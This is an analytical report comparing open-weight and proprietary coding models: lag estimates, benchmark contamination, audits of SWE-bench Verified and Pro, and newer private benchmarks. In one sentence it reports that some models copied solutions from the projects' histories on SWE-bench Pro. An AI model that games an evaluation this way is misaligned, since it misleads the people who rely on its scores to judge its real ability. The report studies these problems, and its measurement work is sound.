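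| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 28 May 2025 | 31.2 min | o1 (39.2 min) | 174 days |

These lags are imprecise. If V3's horizon had been 16 seconds shorter, it would have been no longer than the 18.2 minutes of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and V3 would have been 189 days behind instead of 105. The 95% confidence interval for the May version of R1 runs from 13 to 64 minutes. METR also spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance out of each model, less than it spent on some earlier models, which may have lowered DeepSeek's results.

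The most recent open-weight model in METR's update log, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025. Its time horizon was just under an hour, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released more than eight months earlier. METR has since measured far longer horizons for proprietary models, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

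Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from its own fit to METR's data. It also estimates that the length of tasks proprietary models can handle, known as their time horizon, doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these estimates imply that proprietary models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. Because METR's data include so few measurements of open-weight models, the estimated lag is probably an extrapolation from 2025 and weak evidence about the newest models.

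The lag was even longer on WeirdML, a private test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which describes results from 2025, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and none had matched o1-preview eleven months after its release. On LiveCodeBench, R1 passed o1-mini, which was released on the same day as o1-preview, in a little over four months.

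Hacking draws on many of the same skills as coding. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4 to 7 months behind, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap, and because they use different tests and models, they don't show whether the lag grew again between them.

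### Does the catch-up time halve?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Are Open Models Catching Up?* for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic work. They argue that in each era, open-weight models took half as long to catch up with the first proprietary model as they had in the previous one.

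They chose a separate set of benchmarks for each era and ran most of the tests themselves. The best result of the era on each benchmark counts as 100, and a model's composite score is the average of its results on that scale. HumanEval is one of four tests for the first era. The third era includes two tests of coding and command-line work, as well as web research and a simulated banking task.

| Era | Proprietary model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time |
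|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

The halving depends heavily on which models are in the middle two columns. Cloutier and colleagues start the third era with Claude Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the chosen tests. An open-weight model, GLM-5.2, took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving.

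The estimate for the reasoning era is even more sensitive. On the index that Raschka used, the original R1 already matched o1-preview's level after 130 days, or 4.3 months. By that figure, catching up took slightly longer in the agentic era than in the reasoning era.

The 17-month estimate may also be too high. Epoch AI rates DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, as level with GPT-4, so an open-weight model had probably passed the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo at least two months before Llama 3.1 405B did. Cloutier and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o, the last proprietary model of the first era, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. It did so seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release, a shorter lag than in the second era.

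Open-weight models seem to catch up with proprietary ones much faster now than they did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the steady halving of the lag is based on three data points and disappears under other reasonable choices.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | General capability | 3.5 months on average since 2023 |
| METR, Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | Private software tasks | about 8 months |
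| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Mostly general capability | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Coding index | 1–2 months |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 measures | just under 5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Agentic work, including coding | 4.8 or 6 months |
| Barry | Oct 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
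| Raschka | Dec 2026 | General capability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The estimates differ partly because they count the lag differently, but the choice of tests also matters, even for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which puts it 3.4 months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In hacking, CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

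The two indexes differ even more on Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of Epoch AI's index. The Intelligence Index gives a fixed 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. Epoch AI instead estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models, then finds the capability score that best explains a model's results. An open-weight model that is especially good at coding will therefore tend to look closer to the frontier on the Intelligence Index.

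The estimates also disagree about the size of the gap around the start of 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks puts the gap at its narrowest around the release of R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at its widest around the release of DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024, with V3 trailing by 9.8 months and later open-weight leaders by only about 2 to 3.5 months.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. V3 lacked the long reasoning that R1 added 25 days later, so the lag could really have fallen sharply within a month. A smoothed average over many benchmarks does not show such a jump.

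But the 9.8-month figure is itself doubtful. It depends on Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scoring at least as high as V3 on the Intelligence Index. On Epoch AI's index, V3 is more than five points ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and the first proprietary models to beat V3 were o1-preview and o1-mini, released 105 days before it. METR's time horizons also give a lag of 105 days. The Intelligence Index applies the hard tests of 2026 to models from 2023 and 2024, most of which do badly on them. Because these models' scores are bunched near the bottom of the scale, a difference of a point or two can change which one counts as V3's equal and shift the lag by half a year.

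## Contamination and results on new or private tasks

Suppose that memorised answers raise a proprietary model's score from 75% to 80% and an open-weight model's score from 70% to 75%. Both scores are too high, but the gap of 5 points is still right. In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + I_P - I_O$$

where I_P and I_O are the inflation in the proprietary and open-weight scores, meaning the points that come from contamination or benchmark-directed training and not from general coding ability. Contamination distorts the comparison only when it is unequal. If the open-weight model had gained 8 points instead of 5, the measured gap would have been 2.

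Contamination may inflate open-weight scores more than proprietary ones, because an open-weight model that catches up with a proprietary one comes out later, when a fixed test has been public for longer. In the four months between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, more solutions and discussions of SWE-bench Verified's tasks may have reached the web. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that answers can also leak through synthetic data (training text written by other models). But the human fixes for SWE-bench's tasks were on GitHub before developers trained either model, so the extra four months may have mattered little.

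Dividing the difference in inflation by the pace of proprietary progress converts it to months:

$$\text{hidden lag in months} \approx \frac{I_O - I_P}{\text{points gained per month}}$$

According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, or one point a month. At that pace, three extra points of inflation in an open-weight score would hide about three months of lag. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test of the same kind, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Because scores there are rising faster, the same inflation would hide only about 13 days of lag.

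### Scores before and after a date

LiveCodeBench's dates also let testers check whether a model does worse on problems too new to be in its training data. Jain and colleagues found such drops in both open-weight and proprietary models. The scores of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter code model fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems published after October 2023, around its training cutoff. Codestral, Mistral's open-weight model, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

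GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop on the newer problems, which suggests that greater difficulty doesn't explain the drops in other models' scores. They occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. Leaked LeetCode solutions are therefore the most likely explanation.

The size of the effect is less certain. The base version of DeepSeek's model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about zero on those from September. Chance could account for some of that drop, because LeetCode supplied only around 18 problems a month. Jain and colleagues then scored all models on problems from September 2023 onwards. This excluded the months in which DeepSeek's results were suspect, but about two months of the remaining problems predated GPT-4o's training cutoff, which could have made the gap between open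 and proprietary models look slightly too wide.

### High scores on HumanEval alone

Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench's easy problems with HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests per problem. Proprietary models and open-weight base models each scored about the same on both, but many open-weight models with further training did much better on HumanEval+. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ but by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench as a whole.

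Alibaba's results from late 2024 show the same pattern. Hui and colleagues report that the small Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 84.1% on HumanEval, 3.7 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On LiveCodeBench it scored 10.8% and trailed GPT-4o-mini by 17.5 points.

Difficulty alone could explain part of this, since weak and strong models score similarly on easy problems. But it doesn't explain the results on easy LiveCodeBench problems well, because proprietary models scored about the same on those as on HumanEval+. Jain and colleagues suggest that the extra training data for open-weight models was less diverse. If so, the problem was closer to training aimed at benchmarks than to leaked answers.

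### Why filters miss rephrased problems

Hui and colleagues tried to remove leaked answers by deleting any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test problem. This catches copies but not rephrased versions. One problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises similar to HumanEval, reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a function that does the same job in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open-weight model. The function's comments describe the task in different words, so a ten-word filter would leave it in.

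A search of all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from a Codeforces test set. Among several developers' filters tested on the matching pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4 filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 removed under 1% of both. Open-weight and proprietary developers therefore probably both train on many rephrased test problems.

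Training on rephrased benchmark problems can raise scores even on problems the training data doesn't cover. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rephrased versions of half of MBPP, its score on the other half rose by 7 points. Scores on HumanEval, which they used as a check, generally didn't improve.

Rewording the test problems is another way to look for contamination. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give HumanEval and MBPP problems a new setting, such as a banking system, without changing the underlying task. To check that the method works, they first trained a small Llama model on leaked problems. Its chance of solving an original problem within three attempts rose from 35% to 88%, while its result on the reworded problems fell from 31% to 24%. Among the existing models they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stood out on both benchmarks because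 it did better on the original problems than its results on the reworded ones predicted. They take this as a sign of possible contamination, which would mean that Alibaba's filter missed something. The Claude 3.5 models didn't stand out this way, though Claude may have had an advantage on problems it had reworded.

### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The rate is probably lower among the other tasks, which OpenAI didn't audit because o3 could solve them.

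The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one particular solution. In a task from pylint, a Python code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An otherwise correct solution fails if it uses a different name. A model that has memorized the original fix has a clear advantage on such a task.

OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, that added 6.2 points to its score, or about six months of progress at the pace of the time.

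OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the human fix and the tests, and could vary its questions over 15 turns. A second model graded how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand. All three models could reproduce some fixes or exact details of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could recite a task's description and fix from its ID alone.

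The audit is good evidence of contamination in proprietary models, but OpenAI tested no open-weight models, so it can't show which group gained more from contamination. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, alongside GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model received the issue text piece by piece, without any code, and human experts checked its output for details that the text hadn't yet revealed. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%.

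The 65% figure probably overstates memorisation because it counts cases where a model names the right file or function, which it can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but up to 53% on projects outside it.

The same researchers also disguised the tasks by renaming parts of the code (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering functions, rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it does, and rewording the issue text. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. The disguise didn't lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so the fall on SWE-bench Verified probably reflects familiarity with the original code. The falls differed by up to 8.4 points, enough to shift an estimated lag by about eight months if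 scores rise one point a month. But the test included only one open-weight model, too few to tell whether open-weight models generally rely more on memory.

Developers also differ in how they handle tasks that models may have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. Those scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of a developer that counts every task.

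### Training for the benchmark

Benchmark-directed training can raise a SWE-bench Verified score by far more than contamination does in these estimates. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on worked examples of fixing GitHub issues. The original model scored 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the four fine-tuned versions scored between 34.4% and 40.2%.

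Shibaev and colleagues then tested the four models on other tasks based on Django, the source of nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. All four improved by 2.5 to 4.7 points at writing a missing function, but got worse at completing half-written functions and at repairing broken ones. Their LiveCodeBench scores changed by −2.9 to +1.5 points.

The 30-point gain may reflect a real skill. The original model may have been bad at using the tools in a harness and then learned to use them, an improvement these Django tasks couldn't measure because they involved no tools. But the gain is little evidence of better coding in general. It is also weaker evidence about Moonshot's or DeepSeek's main models, which have much broader training than these small research models.

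### SWE-bench Pro and its grading

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro uses tasks from private code and from projects with licences that discourage commercial reuse, to make it less likely that models have trained on them. When OpenAI questioned models to check for contamination, it found less than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

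*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, found many tests that barely checked the requested feature and one that required a wrong answer. The code in that task should report that 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, but the test passes only if it reports the opposite. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

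Grading errors tend to shrink the measured gap. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, found that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8% of wrong ones, according to *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark*. If those rates apply equally to two models, a true gap of 10 points becomes a measured gap of 10 × (1 − 0.24 − 0.08), or 6.8 points. But the rates can't apply to the newest models, because a perfect model would then score 76%, and the best has reached 80.3%.

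### DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench

Datacurve released its DeepSWE benchmark in May 2026, with 113 tasks from 91 projects. Datacurve commissioned new tasks instead of collecting old fixes, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), so no model could have seen the solutions at launch. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.5 led with 70%. Kimi K2.6 scored 24% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 8%.

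GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 6.4 points in Vals AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, but by 46 points on DeepSWE. Contamination of open-weight models doesn't obviously explain the wider gap, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, a proprietary model, fell almost as far as Kimi did. The two were about a point apart on SWE-bench Verified, and on DeepSWE Claude scored 32% to Kimi's 24%. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so chance could explain that 8-point difference.

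By September, the best open-weight result was much closer to the proprietary ones. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares recent models on an updated DeepSWE, on FrontierCode, which is Cognition's own benchmark, and on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks to complete at a command line. Kimi K3 is the open-weight model here:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
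|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 67.4% | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.9% | 53.3% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 55.8% | 57.9% | 37.3% | 20.3% |

Kimi K3 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by about one task on DeepSWE, so they are effectively level. DeepSWE had also been public for months by then, so it protects less against contamination. On FrontierCode, Kimi trails Claude by 6.7 points, but that gap could be due to chance on a test of 100 tasks.

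Kimi trails Claude by 3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 34 on version 4. Training could have inflated Kimi's score on the older version, but a harder test can also widen the gap without any contamination. Suppose one model's odds of solving a task are always four times another's. If the weaker model solves 95% of an easy test, the stronger one solves 98.7%, a gap of 3.7 points. If the weaker model solves 50% of a harder test, the stronger one solves 80%, a gap of 30 points.

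This simple model doesn't fully explain the Terminal-Bench results. Claude's odds of success are 1.4 times Kimi's on version 2.1 and 4.6 times on version 4. If the ratio had stayed at 1.4, Claude would have scored only about 28% on version 4. Version 4 may require skills that version 2.1 hardly tests, or faulty tasks in version 2.1 may limit the best models' lead. Inflated scores are another possible explanation, but the inflation wouldn't be specific to open-weight models, since Grok 4.6, a proprietary model from xAI, has almost the same two scores as Kimi K3.

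### Unfamiliar and private code

Developers can also meet unfamiliar material when a software library changes. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, asked models to write code for three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2, trailed the best proprietary model by 15 points on the version from 2023, 9 points on the one from November 2024 and 35 points on the one from March 2025. The 35-point gap is consistent with open-weight models doing worse on new material, but the drop to 9 points isn't. Kimi K2 was older than Claude Opus 4.7, which led on the newest version, so part of the gap is the usual lag.

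Code that has never been public protects better against contamination. Open-weight models had a longer average lag on private benchmarks, but few of those benchmarks tested software work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting the tax on invoices. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 28.8% and 18.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

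GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 both ran in Claude Code, so the harness doesn't explain the 10-point gap between them. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, which is too few to establish that Claude is better than GLM, or that Kimi is better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Specific Labs ran each task eight times per model, which reduces the random variation between attempts but not the variation from the choice of tasks. If a model tends to solve a task either every time or never, the standard error of a score near 39% is about 15 points.
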